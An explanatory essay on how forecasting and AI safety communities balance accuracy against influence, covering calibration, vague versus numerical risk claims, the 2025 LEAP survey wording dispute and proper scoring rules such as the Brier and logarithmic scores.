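# Accuracy and influence in forecasting and AI safety communities

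## The conflict between being accurate and being influential

Forecasting and AI safety communities are loose networks of researchers, writers, donors and campaigners who try to work out what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do and how to keep it from doing harm. Their members want their claims to be true and exact, and they want legislators, companies and funders to act on them. These aims often support each other. People listen to forecasters with good records, and researchers whom officials consult hear things that improve their forecasts. The aims conflict when the claim that would persuade an audience is simpler or more certain than the evidence allows, or when saying something true would make the audience stop listening.

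### Calibration, resolution, precision, candour and influence

Accuracy in forecasting includes both *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, and *resolution*, which is the ability to distinguish cases where an event will happen from cases where it won't. In a town where it rains on 20 of every 100 days, a forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But she has no resolution, so her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance on 20 of the 100 mornings, and it rains on 16 of them. He gives a 5 per cent chance on the other 80, and it rains on 4. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are more useful because they show which days are likely to be wet.

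By contrast, a forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance of rain before every wet day and 40 per cent before every dry one would have perfect resolution but poor calibration, because it would always rain after the first forecast and never after the second. A listener who knew this pattern could correct the forecasts, but not the constant 20 per cent, which gives no information about any particular day.

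A claim is more *precise* when its wording and numbers are narrower, which makes it easier for events to show it to be wrong. "AI will disrupt work within a few years" is imprecise because it fits almost any future. A more precise claim is "Unemployment in the United States will pass 10 per cent in some month before January 2030", which may well be false. A more precise claim is usually less likely to be true because it rules out more possibilities.

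*Candour* means volunteering what one believes as well as avoiding falsehoods. Suppose a legislative committee questions a researcher about export rules for computer chips. She answers truthfully but does not mention that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 per cent. She has not lied in the ordinary sense, but she has not been candid. AI safety advocates disagree about whether such silence counts as lying by omission. Candour does not guarantee good calibration, because someone who volunteers all their beliefs may still hold poorly calibrated ones.

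*Influence* is the power to change what other people believe, fund or do, whether or not the claim is true. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views, according to *Effective Altruism*, an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard. Views are a rough proxy for changed minds, but they don't measure whether his warning was accurate.

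### The communities and their money

Forecasting researchers study how well people predict and what makes them better at it. Much of their evidence comes from tournaments of short-range questions, and they call the generalists with the best records in these tournaments superforecasters. Companies such as Manifold Markets run prediction markets, where people bet on an event and the price is a running estimate of its probability.

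The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its members treat accurate belief as a skill to practise. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and time. The Standard traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives far away. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and in 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began urging people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI.

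Many people who work on AI safety came to it through one of those two movements. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, several of the field's best-known researchers say Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction led them to join. Until recently, most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe".

The same people and donors are connected to several organizations in these communities. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, as Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports. EA's patrons include Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype (Yáñez-Richards, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, 2026). EA donors also financed Anthropic's beginnings, and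 one early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was sentenced to 25 years for fraud in 2024. Forecasting research seems to depend on some of the same donors. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile and careless article, lists Coefficient Giving as the majority funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters about AI.

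Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had for many years received much more effective altruism funding than AI, Khaleej Times reported. Still, when ten people from these circles agree about AI risk, their agreement may be weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached their views independently.

Influence has also brought enemies. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that prominent figures in the Trump administration turned against effective altruism in September 2026. They accused the movement of promoting AI "doom". Critics quoted by Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, called the attack a distraction from growing public concern. More money could make this worse. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees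 of AI companies to grow very rich as their firms go public, and to spend some of their wealth on safety politics. He warns that this money will galvanise opponents if it goes narrowly and visibly through the handful of advocacy groups now in Washington.

### What a group gains by being vague

*Power vs Precision*, a LessWrong post by Abram Demski (2021), offers an explanation of why people who value accuracy would settle for less of it, based on how people combine. In the physical world, power is force, which determines the range of arrangements of matter a person could bring about, and precision is the ability to pick one from that range. A bodybuilder has more than enough strength to weave a basket but may still be unable to weave one. Demski extends the distinction to other domains, including the social one, where power is something like the number of people who listen to a speaker and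 precision is the speaker's ability to find just the right words.

Demski imagines a society that cares a great deal about beautiful piles of rock. A careful stacker with a clumsy partner soon stops placing finely balanced stones, because the partner will knock them over. To a first approximation, a team's power is the sum of its members' power, but its precision is only slightly higher than that of its least precise member. Each new member therefore adds power but can't raise the lowest precision in the team, and a careless one lowers it.

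Demski thinks language works roughly this way. If a speaker tells a mixed audience that sunscreen use correlates with skin cancer, many will hear advice against sunscreen. A speaker who foresees this mistake learns to avoid the sentence, which leaves less attention for everything else. Demski writes that with a large and varied enough crowd, "you have about five words".

Demski argues that precision makes delicate joint work possible. Chemists who all know how to avoid contamination can set up experiments in a laboratory that they could never set up in a public food court, and he wants LessWrong to be more like the laboratory. He grants that vagueness can also be useful, because broad, fuzzy ideas survive a lot of confusion. A crowd can therefore work on them together, much as it can move a boulder, though he is not sure this prediction holds.

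His premises imply that a group which must act together may prefer vagueness, though he does not make this argument himself. An open letter that asks for "strong safeguards" on AI can collect signatures from people who want a licensing regime and from people who want a complete halt. If the letter named a specific threshold instead, some people in both groups would not sign. If legislators are swayed by the number of signatures, the vaguer letter has more influence, so drafters have a reason to leave out specific demands even when they know exactly what they want.

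The model rests on an analogy, and Demski offers no data for it. Its weakest part is the minimum, because groups divide their labour and a careful statistician can write a report that less careful colleagues simply endorse. One commenter on the post observed that good methods of thinking may spread from person to person, so precise members can teach the others instead of becoming less precise themselves. Something like this happened in the comments, where readers made Demski more precise. Demski's original example was that sunscreen actually tends to increase the risk of skin cancer, but a reader followed the link and found that the medical page treated this as a myth. After some argument, Demski reworded the line and conceded that the data did not appear to support the first version.

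### The quarrel of 2024

Three years later, people arguing over an event's guest list began to describe the conflict as one between "truth-seeking" and "influence-seeking". The event was Manifest, a festival for people who like prediction markets, which Manifold Markets and the grant-making charity Manifund held in Berkeley in June 2024. The speakers came from all the communities described above and included Yudkowsky, the AI risk researchers Ajeya Cotra and Katja Grace, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. The Guardian reported that events at a Berkeley venue had given a platform to prominent people with links to scientific racism.

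In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Austin (2024) defended his choice of guests for Manifest, a forecasting festival. He was the organiser who had invited most of the special guests, and he posted his defence on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He cared much more about whether a speaker had something to add than whether the speaker had a spotless past. He guessed that only 15 to 25 per cent of attendees identified with EA, and no EA funder had sponsored the event. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, replied that he stayed away because of guests with "edgy" opinions.

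In *Truth-seeking vs Influence-seeking*, posted on 23 June, Young (2024) tried to separate the general question from the dispute. His forum thread opened with quotations from earlier comments, including one by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo expected struggles over AI to become complicated and messy, and to demand more skill than effective altruists have, so he thought their comparative advantage would have to be truth-seeking. He had also argued that excluding people for taboo views selects against original thinkers, and that taboos tend to grow because anyone can win an argument by appealing to one.

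A commenter pointed out to Ngo that comparative advantage depends on trade, so specialising helps only if others will deal with the specialist. If a movement's frankness leads everyone with power to shun it, its discoveries do the world no good. Ngo answered that he was not recommending public debates on the most inflammatory topics. He expected the valuable ideas to be only mildly controversial, and a community with few taboos to be better at coming up with them. This answer narrows his claim considerably, but it doesn't settle who would listen to such a community.

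Nick Laing, writing in Young's thread, held that truth and influence are each close to worthless alone. A perfect strategy for aligning AI with human purposes achieves nothing if its inventors lack the influence to get it implemented, while an influential movement without truth ends up doing what society was already doing. He thought a movement could keep most of its influence by giving up perhaps a tenth of its truth-seeking, leaving alone a few unimportant and explosive topics. He could think of no case where an inquiry that led to a serious cause had then badly damaged the movement, and he suspected that association with Bankman-Fried had done more harm. Young doubted that anyone can tell in advance which topics are dispensable. Several thinkers who shaped the movement also hold views that most people find appalling, and filtering out such views twenty years earlier might have removed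 their good ideas too.

Lukas Gloor rejected the labels and described the conflict as one between considerateness and putting truth above all else. He wrote that a community full of disagreeable people drives considerate people out. His comment received 67 points, the most in the thread, though forum votes come from whoever happens to be reading. Young suspected that the real worry was guilt by association, which Gloor denied. Gloor also didn't accept that letting a community lose its considerate members was the "maximally truth-seeking" course. This is the most important point in the exchange, because people who leave take their knowledge and objections with them, which makes the community less accurate too. Wildeford's absence from Manifest is an example.

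A contributor named Jason argued that most truths would not change any decision the movement could plausibly make, and that someone else will often find a neglected truth later, so staying silent only delays its discovery. He made an exception for AI because humanity probably gets one attempt at building generally intelligent machines, and the effects of a mistake may be permanent.

### Why missing feedback matters

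Social pressure is also least constrained in the cases covered by Jason's exception. Someone who misjudges the chance of a rare, distant or unprecedented catastrophe may never learn of the error, whereas a weather forecaster who exaggerates finds out within days.

Events are slow to show that a forecaster of rare catastrophes is wrong. Suppose that one analyst puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100 each year, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and ten years pass without one. The chance of this was 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, on the higher estimate and 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent, on the lower. An observer who began by thinking each analyst equally likely to be right should now give the more worried one a probability of about 48 per cent. After fifty years without a catastrophe, that probability would still be about 39 per cent. If the catastrophe in question is human extinction, nobody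 would survive it to confirm that the more worried analyst was right.

An audience responds to a claim as soon as it is made. The speaker's expected reward can be written as *qA + S*, where *A* is what she gains by being proved right, *q* is the chance that events settle the matter while she can still benefit, and *S* is what other people give her now, such as attention, grants, friendship or a job. *q* is close to 1 for a forecast of tomorrow's rain but close to 0 for a prediction about a catastrophe decades away, so the reward for the latter depends almost entirely on *S*. Communities keep and promote members whose claims are well received. Even if everyone is honest, social reward therefore mostly determines who stays and advances when events do not weed out those who are mistaken.

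*S* can favour alarm or reassurance. In a group that donors fund to reduce AI risk, a high estimate may be the comfortable one. A young academic whose department thought the subject fringe had reason to give a low estimate, and so does an official serving a president who, Yáñez-Richards reports, calls the risk a hoax. The lack of feedback is therefore a reason to give little weight to the popularity of a warning or a dismissal, not evidence that warnings about AI overstate the risk.

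Critics can catch some errors by checking claims about what AI systems will do by a given date once that date has passed, and by checking whether a person's estimates are consistent with one another. Forecasting researchers have also had experts and superforecasters debate the same long-range questions, most notably in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A good record on short-range questions is a guide to long-range ones only if the same skills apply to both, and hardly anyone has yet been able to test this for risks decades away.

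## Stating a risk claim precisely enough to be wrong

"Advanced AI could well be catastrophic" is a typical warning, and no event could show it to be false. If fifty years pass without a catastrophe, the speaker can reply that she only said one could happen. If faulty hospital software kills a dozen patients, she can say she predicted it. To make the claim checkable, she has to name the event, set a date, state the conditions and choose who will decide whether it happened. A probability means little without these details, which forecasters call an operational definition.

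### From a warning to a checkable claim

Someone making a risk claim has to define the event first, because "catastrophic" covers harms of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used two thresholds. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end, the median was 5 per cent by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress. A listener who hears "catastrophic" can't tell which of these the speaker means, and the speaker may not have decided.

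If she picks the larger one, her claim leaves out a future in which AI systems take control of governments and economies but kill few people. If she fears that outcome, she needs a separate claim for it. She also has to say whether ordinary deaths count. About 60 million people die each year, so between 3 and 4 per cent of the people alive at the start of any five-year period die in it anyway. Counting those deaths would take the total about a third of the way to the threshold.

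The choice of date can change the estimate tenfold. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. The 2100 figure is the most alarming, and hardly anyone who quotes it will be held accountable for it. Suppose she chooses the end of 2050.

A forecast of the risk from "advanced" AI depends on how far AI progresses. The institute asked for separate forecasts for a slow world, where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts' median estimates of the risk by 2050 were 1 per cent in the slow world and 5 per cent in the rapid one. Someone who gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance and, for simplicity, treats every other future as slow would put the overall risk at 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1, or 2 per cent. She can truthfully quote either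 5 or 2 per cent, but an audience that misses the condition will mistake 5 per cent for her overall estimate. If progress turns out not to be rapid, nobody can score the 5 per cent forecast. She must also decide whether her number allows for what governments and companies will do about the danger, since people who heed her warning may prevent the outcome and make her forecast wrong.

Someone then has to rule on whether the event happened, and the hard part is judging whether AI caused it. If terrorists design a virus with a chatbot's help, it is unclear whether AI caused the pandemic. Some of the institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. The person making the claim could count only deaths that would not have occurred without an AI system's own actions, and name a panel to apply that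 rule.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether more than half of its own panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The paper gives two definitions of AGI. The main text defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines it as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A system that was better than nine professionals in ten but worse than the best would meet the first definition and fail the second, so a panel given both could not decide whether it was AGI.

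After these decisions, the speaker's warning might read:

> If most members of a named panel agree at the end of 2030 that AI progress has been rapid, there is a 5 per cent probability that, within some five-year period ending by the end of 2050, AI systems' own actions will kill more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. This counts as having happened if most members of the panel or their successors judge that it has.

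This claim is too detailed to work as a slogan, and each clause she added will have lost her some of the allies that vagueness, on Demski's account, would have kept. But it is now precise enough to be wrong, and someone who thinks the true figure is 0.5 per cent knows what they disagree with her about.

Precisely worded questions sometimes resolve in ways that feel wrong. In the 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released them, so the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count. Anyone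 who had loosely predicted that governments would start blocking powerful models would have claimed a success. The strict wording leaves out part of what the forecasters cared about, but they all answered the same question, so their answers remain comparable.

### What vague words cost

The speaker might still prefer "could well" to "5 per cent". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent described his long effort to stop American intelligence analysts from choosing vague phrases over numbers. In March 1951 they wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase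 to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members who had worked on the text what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about a 20 percent chance of an attack to about 80 percent, and they had all approved the sentence without discovering that they disagreed. Kent found this disagreement within the board more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the reader. The estimate was the office's twenty-ninth, and he wondered whether the board had agreed on any of the others.

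Kent drew up a chart of phrases and odds with a colleague, Max Foster. They started with eleven phrases but cut the number because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them. The final chart had five phrases, "almost certain" (about 93 per cent), "probable" (75), "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7), each with a margin on either side. Kent kept "possible" for important events to which an analyst could not honestly assign odds, and allowed no modifiers. He ruled out "could well", for example, because it suggests odds without committing the writer to any.

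Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted. One accused him of trying to give language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however hard the writer works. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supports both sides. It found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

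Even an agreed vocabulary can be too coarse for rare catastrophes. Kent's lowest phrase covers roughly 2 to 12 per cent, so two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 and 12 per cent would use the same words. The institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 in a slow-progress world at 0.08 per cent, which is below that range.

Kent had one striking case. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) set out to measure how much is lost when probabilities are stated imprecisely. They begin with another case, from 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

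The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Participants answered in percentages. The researchers divided the percentage scale into categories, each representing a verbal phrase, rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the forecasts became. With two categories, for example, every forecast below 50 per cent became 25 per cent and every forecast above it became 75. They measured error with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better.

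| Rounding | Increase in error, all forecasters: mean (median) | Increase in error, superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, as with "we believe" | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven of unequal width, the official US wording of 2015 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

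The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so close to perfect. If someone gives 2 per cent to an event that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 25 per cent multiplies the error by more than 150, even though the event is still rated unlikely. The median losses are a better guide, and they are strong evidence against "we believe" but much weaker evidence against a well-designed scale of seven phrases, which worsened the typical forecaster's score by about 1 per cent. The official scale did better than equal categories because its bands are narrow at the ends, where "remote" means 5 per cent or less. People who warn about unlikely disasters need those fine distinctions among low probabilities.

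The researchers rounded the forecasts themselves, so they never compared people who answered in words with people who answered in numbers. On average, forecasters made their predictions only 76 days before the question closed. Precision continued to improve accuracy across the time spans within the tournament, but those spans were all too short for us to infer whether it would also help with forecasts about 2050.

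### How the question moves the answer

People's estimates also depend partly on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a survey of the public published with its 2023 study of existential risk. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

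The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so the format alone would produce much of the effect. Another suspected the examples and proposed swapping them, with percentages next to lightning strikes and odds next to coin flips and dice. Most respondents probably had no settled number and were influenced by how the question was presented, so neither format gives the public's "real" estimate.

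Whether a change of format shifts experts' estimates as easily matters more, because AI safety advocates quote those estimates. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the study's experts, who had mostly considered the risks before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand, the employee would still be right, but the estimates would look entirely different.

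A dispute in 2025 showed that expert panels have trouble with wording too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, the institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which also produced the 2026 figures above. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. The paper reported this as a 23 per cent chance that the world would most closely mirror that scenario, although the experts had not given a probability.

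Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the difference between a predicted share and a probability in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement there. Someone who expects 30 per cent of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30, whether they are 51 or 99 per cent sure. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote does not mean giving her a 55 per cent chance of victory.

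The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far the answers could diverge. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90 per cent probability if progress is rapid, and with 20 per cent probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent. If she is instead asked for the share of votes, and expects 49 of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 13 in any other, the weighted average is about 21 panelists, or 37 per cent (the post gives a slightly lower figure). The institute scores the squared error, so that average is her best answer. If it scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 13 panelists, or 23 per cent, with no change in her beliefs about AI.

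Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The report itself describes the question one way in the text and another way in a footnote.

The institute accepted the correction and now reports that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes, because votes can be counted even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a co-author, gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. His prediction of his colleagues' votes is still useful, and the institute can reward him for its accuracy. Karger also objected that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which was supported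 by several pieces of evidence.

titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, but thought this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general and the one readers were most likely to quote. The institute's defence is a good reason to ask about votes. It is no reason to report them as a probability, and the new wording cannot recover which question each panelist thought they were answering. titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability directly and then add a question about the panel that researchers can score.

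Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that more scenarios would have tired the respondents. That is a fair account of how to answer the question, but starting the list so high may still change what people think of as slow progress.

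Headlines can also omit a question's conditions. The headline on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 AGI results gave a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100, and named 2050 as the median year on the condition that this happened. Someone with exactly those views would put the chance by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent.

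### When a number claims too much

Critics of numerical forecasts say that a figure such as 5 per cent makes a guess look like a measurement. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council gave this reason for avoiding numbers, Friedman and colleagues report. They also quote a question from an intelligence textbook about what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote their study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

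The tournament results partly answer the textbook's question. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories, each roughly 9 percentage points wide. For such a person, 60 and 70 per cent are different forecasts, but nothing in the study supports distinguishing 62 from 63. The researchers' regressions imply only three or four categories for an ordinary participant of average skill, although the measure also depends on how many forecasts a person made. Ordinary participants did worst at the extremes of the probability scale. When the researchers moved these participants' most confident forecasts towards the middle, the median error fell slightly, which suggests that many of them had been overconfident.

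Claims about extinction need precise numbers even near zero, where the ratio between two probabilities matters more than the difference. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should care a great deal whether the risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and calling both "very unlikely" hides that hundredfold gap. But for probabilities this small, a new question format changed the public's answer by a factor of 750,000. A respondent who types "0.01" may be reporting a considered judgement or reacting to the layout of the form, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

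Readers need to know what a range such as "1 to 15 per cent" describes. In the discussion of the 2023 study, a commenter was surprised at how narrow the 95 per cent confidence intervals for extinction were, with upper bounds only two to five times the lower ones. Another explained that the intervals described what the median member of each group would forecast, not any forecaster's own uncertainty. A range also makes less difference to an immediate decision than people expect. If every probability between 1 and 15 per cent seems equally plausible, the chance of the event is the midpoint, 8 per cent, and the forecaster should bet as if they had given that single number.

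A bare 8 per cent leaves out the estimate's resilience, meaning how far new evidence would move it. Suppose one doctor has seen a side effect in 1 of 10 patients and another has seen it in 100 of 1,000, so both estimate the risk at 10 per cent. If the next patient suffers it, the first doctor's estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, while the second's barely moves. The two estimates are equally useful to a patient choosing today, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for more research should treat them differently.

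The speaker with the 5 per cent claim could say something similar. She might give a one in four chance that her estimate will have risen to 14 per cent by 2030, and a three in four chance that it will have fallen to 2 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, these figures have to average to her present estimate (0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 2 = 5), because if she expected to become more worried on balance, she should be more worried already. If she also names the evidence that would change her estimate, critics have something to check decades before 2050. Resilience doesn't make her estimate more accurate, and she can also misjudge how resilient it is.

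Stating the reasons for an estimate also lets a reader see which parts rest on data and which on a hunch. But readers may not see those reasons, because people pass on numbers more readily than caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts printed a red warning across the tables in case someone separated them from the text.

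Kent also explained why analysts produced such estimates. If they said a question was impossible to answer, the official who had asked it would threaten to take it to people who knew far less. An AI researcher faces the same pressure when a journalist or a minister wants a figure, because they may turn to someone with fewer scruples if she declines. If she has no basis for an estimate, Kent's rule would let her say that a catastrophe is possible, but not attach odds or strengthen the claim with a phrase like "could well". Some critics think that no one has a basis for such estimates about AI, and that the published probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

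## Scoring forecasts so that honesty pays

Forecasters can answer part of this criticism by keeping score. Scores can show who knows something about questions that close within months, but they can't yet show whether anyone is able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in 2050. Scoring the short-term questions can also give forecasters a reason to report what they believe, as long as they have no other incentive to report something different.

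### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.3², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *p* and reports *r*. The score she expects is

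*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she expects the best score when she reports what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021).

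Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome matters because, if the penalty were the gap itself, someone who believed an event was 70 per cent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100 per cent.

The formula also penalises small exaggerations only slightly. Reporting 75 per cent instead of 70 adds 0.0025 to the expected score, so even a modest outside reward can outweigh the penalty.

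### Calibration, resolution and difficulty

A forecaster's average Brier score equals her calibration error minus her resolution plus the difficulty of the questions. For daily rain forecasts, the first two terms are calculated by grouping the days on which she gave the same probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its days on which it rained, averaged over all days. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of wet days and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Difficulty is the overall share of wet days multiplied by the overall share of dry days.

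The town where it rains on 20 days in 100 has a difficulty of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The table shows the scores of the three forecasters from the start of the report, and of an overconfident forecaster who rounds 80 per cent up to 100 and 5 per cent down to 0.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Difficulty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 80% on 20 days, 5% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
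| 100% on those 20 days, 0% on the rest | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 60% before every wet day, 40% before every dry one | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who always says 20 per cent gets the same score as the one who says 60 or 40, although only the second forecaster's predictions are useful to a listener. Anyone choosing whom to consult should therefore look at the parts of the score as well as the total.

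Question difficulty is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, but it distorts comparisons between people who answered different ones. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this result in terms of the true probability of each event. Someone who knew every true probability would still average a score of 0.25 on fair coin tosses, while a mediocre forecaster could score far better by predicting no rain in a desert.

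### Confident errors

The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, because *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*) is largest when *r* equals *p*. It differs in how it treats people who were sure and wrong.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock recalled in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70 per cent chance of winning the US presidency, while the most overconfident gave her 95 or 98. When she lost in 2016, those forecasts got Brier scores of 0.49, 0.90 and 0.96, and logarithmic penalties of 1.2, 3.0 and 3.9. A forecast of 100 per cent would have got a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. A single election can't show which forecasters were better,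 since events with a 30 per cent chance happen often.

The choice of score matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. Suppose a forecaster believes that a risk is 1 per cent but reports 0.01 per cent. Her expected penalty under the Brier score is about 0.0001, a hundredth of the penalty for reporting 60 per cent when she believes 70. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the same understatement is 0.036, compared with 0.022 for reporting 60 when she believes 70. The Brier score therefore gives her almost no reason to think hard about whether a small risk is really a hundred times smaller. The logarithmic score gives her more reason to do so, but a single confident mistake can ruin a long and otherwise excellent record.

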